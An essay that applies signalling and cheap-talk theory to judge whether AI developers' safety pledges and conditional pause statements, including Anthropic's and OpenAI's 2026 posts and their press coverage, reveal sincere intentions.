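# What AI Developers' Affiliations and Pledges Reveal About Their Intentions

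## What an outsider can infer about a developer's intentions

Companies that build advanced AI models make public promises about safety that no law requires. A group of them agreed voluntary commitments with the White House in July 2023, more commitments followed at the AI summit in Seoul, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on how they will handle dangerous models. The companies also join industry bodies, and their staff sign open letters. Outsiders use these acts to infer what a company intends, which is hard to do well. Economists have studied the same problem in contracts, and political scientists have studied it in the behaviour of rival states. Much of the theory that applies to AI developers comes from their work.

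Suppose that two developers publish the same promise to halt a project if its model turns out to be dangerous. One company's leaders mean it, while the other's expect that nobody will hold them to it and would carry on. The two companies look alike for now because neither has a dangerous model yet. To tell them apart, an outsider has to find some other difference.

### What an intention is, and who is trying to read it

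An intention is what a developer plans to do in stated circumstances. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, whose *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines how governments judge their adversaries, similarly defines political intentions as a state's foreign policy plans, as distinct from its motives. Her category of the opportunistic state fits the insincere developer rather well. Such a state does not actively seek to change the existing order, but it may plan to take an easy opportunity to do so if one arises. Until then, an observer may see little to distinguish it from a state satisfied with that order.

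A developer's intentions are distinct from its capabilities and incentives. A developer that has already released a model for anyone to download cannot recall it, whatever it intends. Investors waiting for a product give a company a reason to continue, but its leaders may still plan to stop. Later conduct is the best evidence of an intention, but it can mislead. A company may break a promise it meant to keep because it loses its resolve or its chief executive leaves, or it may halt only because a regulator orders it to, even though it never meant its promise.

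Outsiders have different reasons for trying to infer a developer's intentions, and different information to go on. Sarita Rosenstock's *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies signalling theory to AI companies and names AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators among the audiences. A regulator may be deciding whether a voluntary promise makes a rule unnecessary, while a competitor wants to know whether it can slow down without falling too far behind. The competitor also has a fair idea of how much a delay would set a company back. A job applicant can question future colleagues, but most of the public has only the press release.

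Outsiders all know less than the people inside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, lists training data, model architectures, safety and security measures, and how decisions are made as things a developer might choose to disclose. How a developer makes decisions matters most for judging a promise to halt, because it covers who can stop a project and on what grounds. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), outsiders learn only what companies choose to tell them under the voluntary commitments, and no forum exists in which a company must justify a safety decision. Regulators in Europe are somewhat better placed, since developers that signed the EU's code of practice for AI have committed to reporting serious incidents to the EU AI Office. But a report on what went wrong will not include a developer's plan for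 a case that has not yet arisen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside assessors with access to non-public information, adds that external information is often misleading and may not reveal major risks.

### How far a pledge should move belief

A signal is anything observable about a developer that an outsider can use to revise a belief about it. Rosenstock notes that signals include not only announcements but also what a company leaves unsaid and what it visibly does or fails to do, and that the company does not get to choose which of these other people treat as informative. The developer's type is the hidden trait that the observer wants to learn. For a promise to halt, the relevant type is whether the developer would keep the promise under pressure, and a developer that would is called sincere here. This definition is harsh on a company that means well but would give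 way, but an outsider relying on the promise needs to know whether the company would keep it.

A signal's value depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often sincere developers send it than insincere ones do. In an invented example, 40 of 100 developers are sincere and would halt, and the other 60 would not. An observer who knows nothing else about a developer therefore gives it a 40% chance of being sincere. If 95% of the sincere developers make the pledge, and 80% of the insincere ones also make it because it is good publicity, then 38 sincere and 48 insincere developers have made it. Learning that a developer has made the pledge raises the chance that it is sincere from 40% to 44%.

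Suppose instead that the pledge deters insincere developers, so that 70% of the 40 sincere developers make it but only 10% of the 60 insincere ones do. Then 28 sincere and 6 insincere developers have made it, and the probability that a developer who made it is sincere rises to 28 out of 34, or 82%. The odds of sincerity before the pledge were 40 to 60 in both cases. In general, the odds after a signal equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

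| Invented case | Sincere who pledge | Insincere who pledge | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pledge | Belief after no pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular pledge | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 44% | 14% |
| Demanding pledge | 70% | 10% | 7 | 82% | 18% |

When nearly every company makes a pledge, an observer learns almost nothing about a company's sincerity from its signing, but declining is strong evidence against it. In the popular case, belief that the company is sincere falls from 40% to 14% if it declines (last column). An outsider may therefore learn more from the one company that stays out of an agreement than from the ten that sign, provided that sincere companies rarely have other reasons to stay out.

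The percentages in the table are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example still shows why observers need to ask how often an insincere developer would make such a promise. They tend to ask whether a sincere developer would make it, and the answer is nearly always yes. Insincere developers may be just as likely to make a statement that requires no sacrifice, which economists call cheap talk. A signal can be more informative if it requires a greater sacrifice from insincere developers than from sincere ones.

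A sincere developer has reason to care about this, because it may get no credit for a trait that nobody can see. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) models a case in which a party's type is how tempted it is to break a promise. A borrower offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to put in, and the borrower later repays or defaults. If she defaults, a court seizes the assets she pledged, and only she knows their value. Under Li's formulas, a borrower with assets of 0.24 can credibly offer a rate of at most 20%. The investor then puts in 0.2, she owes exactly 0.24, and she earns 0.16. A borrower with assets of 0.75 or more can credibly offer 50%, attract 0.5 and earn 0.25. But if investors trusted everyone who offered 50%, the weak borrower would make the same offer, take the 0.5, default, lose her 0.24 and end up with 0.76.

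So the strong borrower cannot prove her strength by offering more. Weak and strong borrowers also cannot settle on one offer that the strong would repay and the weak would default on. The strong would switch to a slightly lower rate, which attracts only people who expect to pay interest, and the shared offer would collapse. Given a standard assumption about how investors interpret unexpected offers, Li proves that every borrower ends up on terms that the weakest could honour, and earns what the weakest would earn. The share of strong borrowers makes no difference to this result, whereas the 40% mattered a good deal in the pledge example.

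The theorem does not apply directly to AI pledges, because a pledge is not a loan and a developer has no interest rate to adjust. But it does show that an honest party may gain nothing from privately knowing that it is honest. It also suggests that when outsiders cannot tell which parties are more committed, the only promises offered may be those that even the least committed would keep.

### Whether anyone can detect an intention

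Rosenstock draws a stronger conclusion than the arithmetic seems to require. She considers two agents who assert the same ethical commitments. One states what it actually intends to do, and the other says what customers and regulators want to hear. On whether anyone can tell them apart, she answers that "intentions" are "not the sorts of things that can be detected".

Rosenstock's reasons come from how signals acquire meaning. In the simplest model, a sender sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails and sends one of two messages to a receiver who cannot see the coin. The messages have no meaning of their own, but come to mean heads or tails when the sender uses them consistently and the receiver finds that acting on them works. Likewise, Rosenstock argues, a promise to behave well signals an intention to do so only if the companies that make such promises reliably behave well, which the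 words alone cannot establish. She adds that an intention is visible only through behaviour in some context, so an observer who studies intentions and neglects the context will predict badly.

This seems to me to rule out mostly certainty about a developer's intentions rather than knowledge of them, because a promise can meet Rosenstock's own condition to a greater or lesser degree.

If 70% of sincere developers and 10% of insincere ones make a promise, the promise is a fairly reliable sign of good behaviour. An outsider who was 40% confident that a developer was sincere can be 82% confident after seeing the promise, and has learned something about a plan that nobody observed directly. Her argument does succeed against an outsider who assumes that a developer plans to do whatever it promises.

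The 70% and the 10% are also hard to estimate in practice, because someone must have watched many developers make the promise and then face the test. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and few of their promises have been seriously tested. Historians struggle to establish intentions even with better records. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how American and British officials judged Soviet and Nazi intentions. She set aside whether the officials were right, which would have required first establishing what the leaders in Moscow and Berlin believed their own intentions to be.

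Scholars of international relations have had the same argument about states. Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, holds that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2016) responded in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* *Against Optimism*, a chapter in a later book by Rosato, contests one argument for optimism about reading intentions, that many weak clues can add up to a dependable one. Ten independent clues, each as weak as the popular pledge, would together raise belief from 40% to about 79%. But if a company signs ten pledges out of a single wish to look responsible, the pledges are not independent, and an observer has something closer to one clue than ten.

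Intentions are also harder to infer because they can change over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that standard signalling models treat a state's type as fixed, even though its leaders and their aims change. They also doubt that a state's conduct today is a good guide to how it would act once AI has made it far more powerful. Both concerns apply to companies. A developer that trails its rivals may promise to halt, then face the decision years later, when it is ahead and has a new board. Even good evidence about a developer's current plan is therefore much weaker evidence about what it will do when that decision comes.

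### Whether a company has intentions at all

A company's founders, board, investors and staff may want different things, though the discussion so far has treated the developer as a single mind. A founder may want to halt development, investors may want a return, and the research staff may disagree among themselves, so it is not obvious whose plan counts as the company's.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that some groups are agents in their own right, with views that are not simply the sum of their members' views. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) describes three workers in an employee-owned company who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

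| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every employee rejects giving up the pay rise, yet a majority accepts each reason for doing so. The group therefore keeps the pay rise if it votes on the conclusion, but gives it up if it votes on each reason and adopts the conclusion that follows.

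A board deciding whether to halt a project could split in the same way over whether the model is dangerous, whether a halt would help and whether the company could survive one. Its decision would then depend on its procedure. Pettit observes that the same conflict arises over time, when a group's earlier judgements commit it to an answer that its members now reject. A pledge is one such earlier judgement. When the company builds a dangerous model, the board can apply the published policy or vote afresh. If the company's rules require the board to apply the policy, the company might halt even if every director dislikes the policy.

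Not everyone accepts that such a group has a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes the objection that if each member intends to keep the group's decisions consistent, the members' own intentions explain everything, and there is no need to suppose a group mind. An outsider doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on either view, asking what a company intends means asking what its decision-making process would produce in the stated circumstances. The answer depends as much on who holds the authority as on what anyone sincerely wants.

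That is why an honest employee can be a poor guide. Suppose a safety researcher tells a journalist that her company would certainly stop. She believes this and would vote for it. Rosenstock argues that such a statement may be an honest report of one person's intentions and still be useless as a signal of what the company will do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of safety researchers at companies that would halt give this assurance, and 85% at companies that would not, because people who believe in the promise are drawn to the work at both. Her assurance then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which raises a 40% belief that the company would halt to 41%. A journalist would learn more by asking her who can stop a training run, and what happened the last time someone tried.

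## Statements that cost nothing to make

A company that says it takes safety seriously, or that it would slow down if it had to, is usually engaging in cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define this as costless, nonbinding messages that a listener cannot verify but that may still change what the listener believes. They argue that it would be a mistake to ignore all cheap talk, because even someone who lies whenever it benefits them will sometimes benefit more from telling the truth.

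In the simplest example, a firm wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. One job needs high ability, while the other suits someone of low ability, because an able person would get bored and do it badly. Sally knows her own ability and the firm doesn't. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability regardless, and the firm will learn nothing. Her claim is equally easy to make in both cases, but she wants the firm to know the truth only in the first.

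The firm could also ignore Sally even when she has no reason to lie, in which case she might as well talk nonsense. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this a babbling equilibrium. According to the notes, every cheap-talk game has one, and talk can inform only if the two sides' preferences at least partly overlap. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people who share a language often babble when their interests agree. They think people start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

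### How much a biased speaker can convey

An AI developer's interests partly overlap with those of its listeners. It may want to seem more cautious than it is, but not vastly more, since a reputation for extreme caution could frighten investors or lead staff to expect a halt that the company doesn't plan. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses speakers with a limited bias of this kind and shows that they in effect reveal only which part of a scale the truth lies in.

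In the standard version of their model, the developer's true caution is a number t between 0 and 1, and a regulator initially considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants its estimate y to be as close as possible to t, so it loses (y − t)². The developer wants the estimate to be t + b, where b is a bias known to both sides, so it loses (y − t − b)².

Precise claims aren't credible in this setting. If b is 1/8 and the regulator believes the numbers it is given, a developer at 0.5 will claim 0.625. If the regulator responds by subtracting 1/8 from every claim, the developer will add another 1/8, and so on.

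Suppose instead that the developer can make only two statements, "we are not very cautious" and "we are cautious", and that the scale divides between them at x. The regulator's best estimate is x/2 after the first statement and (1 + x)/2 after the second. A developer exactly at x must like the two estimates equally, or its neighbours on one side would switch statements. Its preferred estimate, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

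x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 1/8, the scale divides at 0.25, and the regulator's estimate is either 0.125 or 0.625. A developer at 0.2 wants an estimate of 0.325. The low estimate misses that by 0.2 and the high one by 0.3, so the developer admits it is not very cautious. A developer at 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.425, which is closer to 0.625, so it claims to be cautious.

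The same reasoning shows that with more statements, each segment of the scale must be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 1/8, a third segment would have to be longer than 1, the length of the whole scale, so only two fit. With b = 1/4 or more, even a second segment doesn't fit, and nothing the developer says is informative.

| Bias b | Most statements that can be credible | Where the scale divides |
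|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 4 | 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | Nowhere |

The surviving statements are vague because vagueness rules out small lies. The developer at 0.2 would like to exaggerate its caution a little, but the only exaggeration available is larger than it wants. The more flattering statement is also the vaguer one. With b = 1/8, "we are cautious" covers three quarters of the scale, so developers at 0.3 and 0.95 both say it. The more cautious of the two cannot distinguish itself by what it says, much as Li's strong borrower could not by offering a higher rate.

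Vague talk is still better than silence for both sides. With b = 1/8, the regulator's average squared error falls from about 0.083 without talk to 0.036 with the two statements, and the developer's average loss falls by the same amount.

Nobody has measured b for an AI company, so a regulator cannot tell which row of the table applies. The model also assumes that the speaker feels no reluctance to lie. Farrell and Rabin mention bargaining experiments in which people who could talk did better than should be possible under the theory, and suggest that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. A listener who applies the model to every executive may therefore be too suspicious of some of them.

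### Promises to slow down if others do

A developer can also change its plans after announcing them. Farrell and Rabin call a statement about a plan self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry out the plan once others believe the statement. They call it self-signalling if only a speaker who intends to carry out the plan would want others to believe the statement.

A statement can pass the first test and fail the second. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, while the other gets 8. "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag does better by joining in (9) than by hunting rabbits (8). But a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also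 wants the other to believe the statement, since she then gets 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a statement is not credible. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument but suspect that talking would help the hunters anyway.

Developers that would all prefer a joint slowdown to a race are in a similar position. A developer that says it would slow down if its rivals did may be sincere, but one planning to race ahead would also want its rivals to believe it would slow down. With the hunters' payoffs, hunting the stag makes sense only if the other hunter is at least 87.5% likely to do the same. Words alone may not create that much confidence, so even a sincere developer has good reason to insist on verification.

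The promise is worth even less if each developer would rather race whatever the others do. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to cooperate fails both tests. When a company offers to slow down if others do, outsiders usually can't tell which of these situations the company believes it is in.

### One sentence for several audiences

Regulators, staff and investors all hear a public statement, and they don't all want to hear the same thing. This can make the speaker more credible. Farrell and another economist, Robert Gibbons, showed in 1989 that having a second audience can deter a speaker from misleading the first.

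Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for caution gains any developer 3 points with regulators. With investors, it loses a cautious developer 2 points and an incautious one 4, because the incautious developer's investors invested expecting speed. If each developer could talk to the two groups separately, it would promise caution to regulators and speed to investors, and neither group would learn anything. If it has to make one clear statement to both, claiming caution leaves the cautious developer 1 point better off and the incautious one 1 point worse off. Only the cautious developer makes the claim, so regulators can believe it.

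This stops working when the statement is ambiguous. Suppose regulators read a sentence as a promise of caution, while investors notice its conditions and mark the company down by only a quarter as much as they would for a clear promise. The cautious developer now gains 2.5 and the incautious one gains 2, so both use the sentence and it no longer distinguishes them. It reassures regulators only until they realise that every developer would use it.

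### How the press read "When AI builds itself"

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic post by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, prompted a dispute about this kind of statement. Most of the post presents evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. Favaro and Clark also warn that the trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, and that humans might then lose control.

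They say the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development of the most advanced AI. If there were systems to verify a slowdown, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other leading developers verifiably did the same. They don't ask anyone to pause now. They argue that a company pausing alone would achieve much less, because it would change who was in the lead without starting the wider deliberation they want.

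Several outlets reported this option as a demand. Tech Times' *Anthropic Calls for Global Pause on AI Development* (2026) added under the headline that the company hoped a global hiatus would take effect soon, which has no basis in the post. Nolan's Fortune article, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), explained that the pause depended on several labs in several countries stopping together, but the rest of its headline said that Anthropic "urges a global pause on development". The Insider's Russian-language report, *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ*, introduced the post as a call to slow or suspend AI development, then quoted the passage that asks only for the option to do so.

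Other journalists reported the text more accurately. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* carried the same Reuters report, and both headlines included Anthropic's call for a plan. Axios' headline, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), did not mention a pause.

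A company that demands an immediate pause is asking to halt its own business, which an insincere developer would be reluctant to do. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing that same week. Someone who read only the Tech Times headline might therefore have taken the post as strong evidence of caution. An insincere developer could much more easily say what Anthropic actually wrote, because it would not have to slow down until its rivals did.

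The post also includes the statistic that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. This is alarming to someone who fears recursive self-improvement, but attractive to someone thinking of buying shares. Nolan reported that some observers wondered whether the warning was partly a way to stir up hype before the listing. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing" in the warning along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Both could be present, and the wording alone doesn't show how much of each there was.

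### Whether the vagueness was deliberate

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligent AI, objected that the post did not call for a pause and accused Anthropic of being deliberately vague. It said that Anthropic and OpenAI express concern to people who worry about AI and optimism to investors and enthusiasts, without committing to anything concrete. It also cited a CNN interview in which Clark, when asked whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down or pause, began by saying that the company was going to keep building.

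Some readers of ControlAI's essay disagreed. One replied that wanting the option to pause later is a clear and reasonable goal, distinct from wanting a pause now. Someone who thinks AI will probably go well with sensible precautions would want that option as one of the precautions, but would see an immediate pause as a great waste. Such a person would disagree with ControlAI about how dangerous AI is.

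Another reply accused ControlAI of quoting the interview selectively. Clark had gone on to talk about easing off the accelerator, and ControlAI had presented one answer as dodging the subject of losing control when that answer ended on the subject. Readers also objected that ControlAI had quoted only two sentences of a post that explains its reasoning at some length. One reader noted that the post commits to organising discussions and publishing the results, but accepted that this was much weaker than a promise to pause.

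The first reply seems right that the position is coherent, but it is still vague where it matters. Anthropic writes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, yet its post proposes none of these. ControlAI may be right that this was deliberate, but a company that had not yet made up its mind would probably write the same thing. In Crawford and Sobel's model, too, a speaker whose statements are all true still ends up being vague, so vagueness is weak evidence of bad faith.

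The Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, changed its tone over the year. In June, its *Statement* (2026) presented Anthropic as sounding the alarm and urging companies to consider slowing down. In November, its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quoted the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accusing Anthropic of having "two faces". He said the company's executives warn the public about recursive self-improvement while boasting to investors that it is their competitive advantage.

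The institute charges that Anthropic gives different messages to different audiences, but its evidence is uneven. Some of it comes from Anthropic's listing documents, which people worried about AI can read as easily as investors can. The two messages are also compatible, since a company can believe both that a technology is dangerous and that it is ahead in building it. A leaked investor presentation from 2023 is better evidence. According to the institute, Anthropic used it to promise a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" in the same year that it warned publicly about using advanced AI in AI research.

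### OpenAI's post four days later

OpenAI published a similar proposal on 8 June. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They also said that the company's first goal is to build an automated AI researcher, and predicted that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. The Decoder considered the proposal somewhat at odds with these goals.

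The press again grouped the two companies together. Semafor reported that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in filing to go public and in calling for a potential slowdown, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that calls for a slowdown were growing. But OpenAI had committed to less than Anthropic. Favaro and Clark at least write what they expect Anthropic to do if its rivals verifiably slow down, while Altman and Pachocki don't say what they expect OpenAI to do in that case, or who would decide that a slowdown was needed.

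The second post probably also adds little evidence of caution. Once Anthropic had published its version without obvious harm, a competitor could easily make a similar statement, whatever it intended.

### What could show the post to be false

Some statements in a company's post are more than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and information that a listener can verify at the other. A statement that events could expose as false falls in between, because a false one puts the speaker's reputation at risk. The claims in Anthropic's post are spread widely along this continuum.

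| Claim or promise | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026 | Company records, which outsiders can't see unless Anthropic lets them in |
| Claude's code will be better than human code within the year | A fair comparison of the two when the year is over |
| AI systems "could" manage tasks that take a person weeks in 2027 | Very little, because "could" allows for the opposite |
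| Anthropic expects that it would slow down if rivals verifiably did | Rivals verifiably slow down and Anthropic carries on |
| Anthropic will organise conversations in the coming months and publish the outcome | The months pass with no conversations or no publication |

METR, an independent research organisation, has since checked the main factual claim, that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It spent 11 weeks investigating and published its report in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of an outside index, so the check was not wholly independent.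 The result suggests that Favaro and Clark were not inventing the trend to attract investors, but it is not evidence of whether Anthropic would pause.

The conditional promise to slow down matters most here, but nobody can test it until the leading developers can verify each other's conduct. The promise to hold conversations required rivals only to attend. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic would bring together policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and would publish the results. By early December 2026, six months later, no public record of either the conversations or a publication was easy to find. The conversations may have taken place in private.

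Two other initiatives are easy to mistake for them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. That request has the same aim, but it was a joint statement by staff rather than the published outcome of a discussion. Anthropic has also described a series of conversations with outside groups, but those began with moral formation and were due to move on to work, institutions and the distribution of power.

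"The coming months" has no end date, so Anthropic can still keep its promise. Doing so would reveal little about whether it would ever pause, since any developer can easily hold some meetings. Quietly dropping the promise would reveal more, because a company that intended to build support for a coordinated slowdown would have had every reason to hold the meetings.

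## When cost makes a signal credible

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence worked out when a costly act can reveal what words alone can't. He considered employers who, like the firm considering Sally, can see whether an applicant has a degree but not how able she is. Spence assumed that less able people find a degree harder to get, so a degree can identify the able applicants even if, as he also assumed, it doesn't make them more productive.

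### The difference in cost

Suppose that outsiders trust any developer that sends a certain signal, and that their trust is worth 10 to sincere and insincere developers alike. Sending the signal costs a sincere developer 4 and an insincere one 12. A sincere developer gains 6 by sending it, while an insincere one would lose 2, so only the sincere developer sends it. Economists call this separating, because an observer can tell the two types apart by their behavior.

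A small change in these numbers can lead to pooling, in which both types of developer behave alike. If trust is worth 15 instead of 10, the insincere developer gains 3 by sending the signal, so it does. If trust is still worth 10 but the signal costs each developer 4, both gain 6 by sending it, so both do.

| Value of trust | Cost to a sincere developer | Cost to an insincere developer | Who sends the signal |
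|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 12 | Only the sincere one |
| 15 | 4 | 12 | Both |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | Both |
| 10 | 11 | 20 | Neither |

A signal can separate sincere companies from insincere ones only if the value of being trusted is more than the signal costs a sincere company and less than it costs an insincere one. A large cost alone doesn't make a signal credible, because an insincere company could spend the same $50 million on a safety conference as a sincere one. A signal can also stop working when trust becomes more valuable, for example because a government contract now depends on it.

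Outsiders would eventually notice that insincere developers were sending the signal, and would trust it less. Suppose that complete trust is worth 15, partial trust is worth proportionately less, and 40 of the 100 developers are sincere, as before. If all 100 sent the signal, outsiders would still give each a 40% chance of being sincere. That much trust is worth only 6, which is less than the 12 the signal costs insincere developers. Some of them would stop sending it, until outsiders gave each remaining sender an 80% chance of being sincere, which is worth exactly 12. This happens when the senders are the 40 sincere developers and 10 of the 60 insincere ones. The likelihood ratio is then 6, so the signal is informative, but one sender in five is insincere.

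This correction doesn't happen if the signal costs every developer 4. Even a 40% belief is worth 6 to a developer, which is more than the signal costs, so all 100 keep sending it and outsiders still learn nothing from it.

Spence assumed that some people find studying harder than others, which makes education a more costly signal for them. But publishing a promise to halt a dangerous project takes every developer the same effort. The costs can differ only later, when a developer that never meant to halt has to choose between breaking its word and giving up the project.

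### Four ways to pay for a promise

The political scientist James Fearon adapted this reasoning to states in 1997. He described two ways for a government to make its intentions credible, which he called tying hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020) argues in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that there are four. The sender may bear a cost now or later, and the amount may or may not depend on what the sender does next. Fearon's two mechanisms cover only two of these four combinations.

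In October 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that applies all four to AI. Most examples in this table are based on the paper's suggestions, but the deposit example adapts an idea of Patell and Guest's.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Whether keeping the promise changes the cost | Example for an AI developer |
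|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender that breaks its promise pays | Publicly promising to test every model before release |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a large facility for testing models |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Keeping a continuous account of how it uses its AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, a sender that keeps its promise gets something back | Paying a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the promise |

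Tying hands is attractive because a sincere developer loses nothing by it. A company that promises to test every model, and does, never incurs the penalty for breaking its promise. But the promise is credible only if there is a penalty. If customers, staff and regulators would ignore a broken promise, an insincere developer also loses nothing by making one, and the promise is cheap talk. Companies' broken promises to pause give some idea of how large the penalty is in practice.

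A sunk cost is money that stays spent whatever the developer does next. Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that this spending can still be informative, because a dishonest sender is less willing to pay for something that only helps it keep a promise it doesn't plan to keep. A testing facility, for example, is mostly a waste to a company that doesn't intend to test its models. Quek defines a pure sunk cost more strictly, as one that doesn't make the promise any easier to keep. The facility does make testing easier, so under his definition it would count as partly a reducible cost. The equity an employee forfeits by resigning over safety comes closer to a pure sunk cost.

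Installment costs fall due in the future. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base in an allied country, building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost. Announcing the base costs nothing on the day. A developer can likewise announce ten years of funding for a safety team at no immediate cost, then cut the budget in the second year. Quek distinguishes future costs that the sender can avoid from those it can't, and notes that a sender may have to give up the option of avoiding them to be believed. The developer could, for instance, sign a contract that obliges it to fund the team for the full ten years.

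Reducible costs are the least familiar. Quek compares them to packing your bags before threatening to move out after a quarrel. Packing is a nuisance, but if you leave, you have already done part of the work. Governments do something similar when they build bomb shelters, which may not help win a war but make fighting one less costly. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. It was among the last reports Nikita Khrushchev received before he wrote to propose a settlement.

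To show it would halt, a developer could likewise renegotiate its contracts so that customers couldn't claim damages for a late model, though it might have to offer them a discount now. A sincere developer would get some of that money back if it had to halt, while an insincere one would have paid for protection it never meant to use. CSET suggests investment in more interpretable AI models, whose workings people can understand, as another reducible cost. That is a weaker signal of caution, since a company might make the same investment just to sell to banks or hospitals that need explanations.

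### How people respond to costly signals

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. They also read about one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

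| Mechanism | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs, tied hands and reducible costs all made the threat significantly more believable than no cost. High installment costs also made it more believable, but not significantly, perhaps because people discount costs a sender has yet to incur. A low cost helped only when it was reducible. In the other three experiments it seemed to lower credibility slightly, though these differences could also be chance. Fearon had suggested that a small signal might backfire because a sender who could have done more and didn't may be showing the limits of its resolve. A developer that makes a token grant to safety research may run the same risk.

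The figures are less useful for ranking the mechanisms. The costless threat was the same in every experiment, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the 0.85 points that a high sunk cost added, so participants were evidently responding to how Quek described the cost as well as to its size. Even the lowest of these averages is above the middle of the scale, which supports Farrell and Rabin's view that people don't simply ignore cheap talk.

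The experiments also concern threats between imaginary countries, and they measure what observers believe, which may be wrong. In an earlier experiment that Quek describes, he randomly gave some players more resolve than others. The resolved players were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative, but the players who received it were no more likely to back down than those who didn't. A developer could therefore give up a lot to send an honest signal and find that the public ignores it.

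### Why reassurance costs honest developers too

It is usually easier to prove that you would fight than that you wouldn't. Yoder compares states that want to look resolute with states that want to look peaceful. A government that sincerely threatens war can commit itself to a penalty for backing down without losing anything, because it will never incur the penalty. A government with peaceful aims usually has to give something up. If it cuts its army, it becomes more vulnerable to third countries. If it signs an arms control agreement, this proves its intentions only if the agreement favours the other side, since a hostile government would also sign one that favoured itself.

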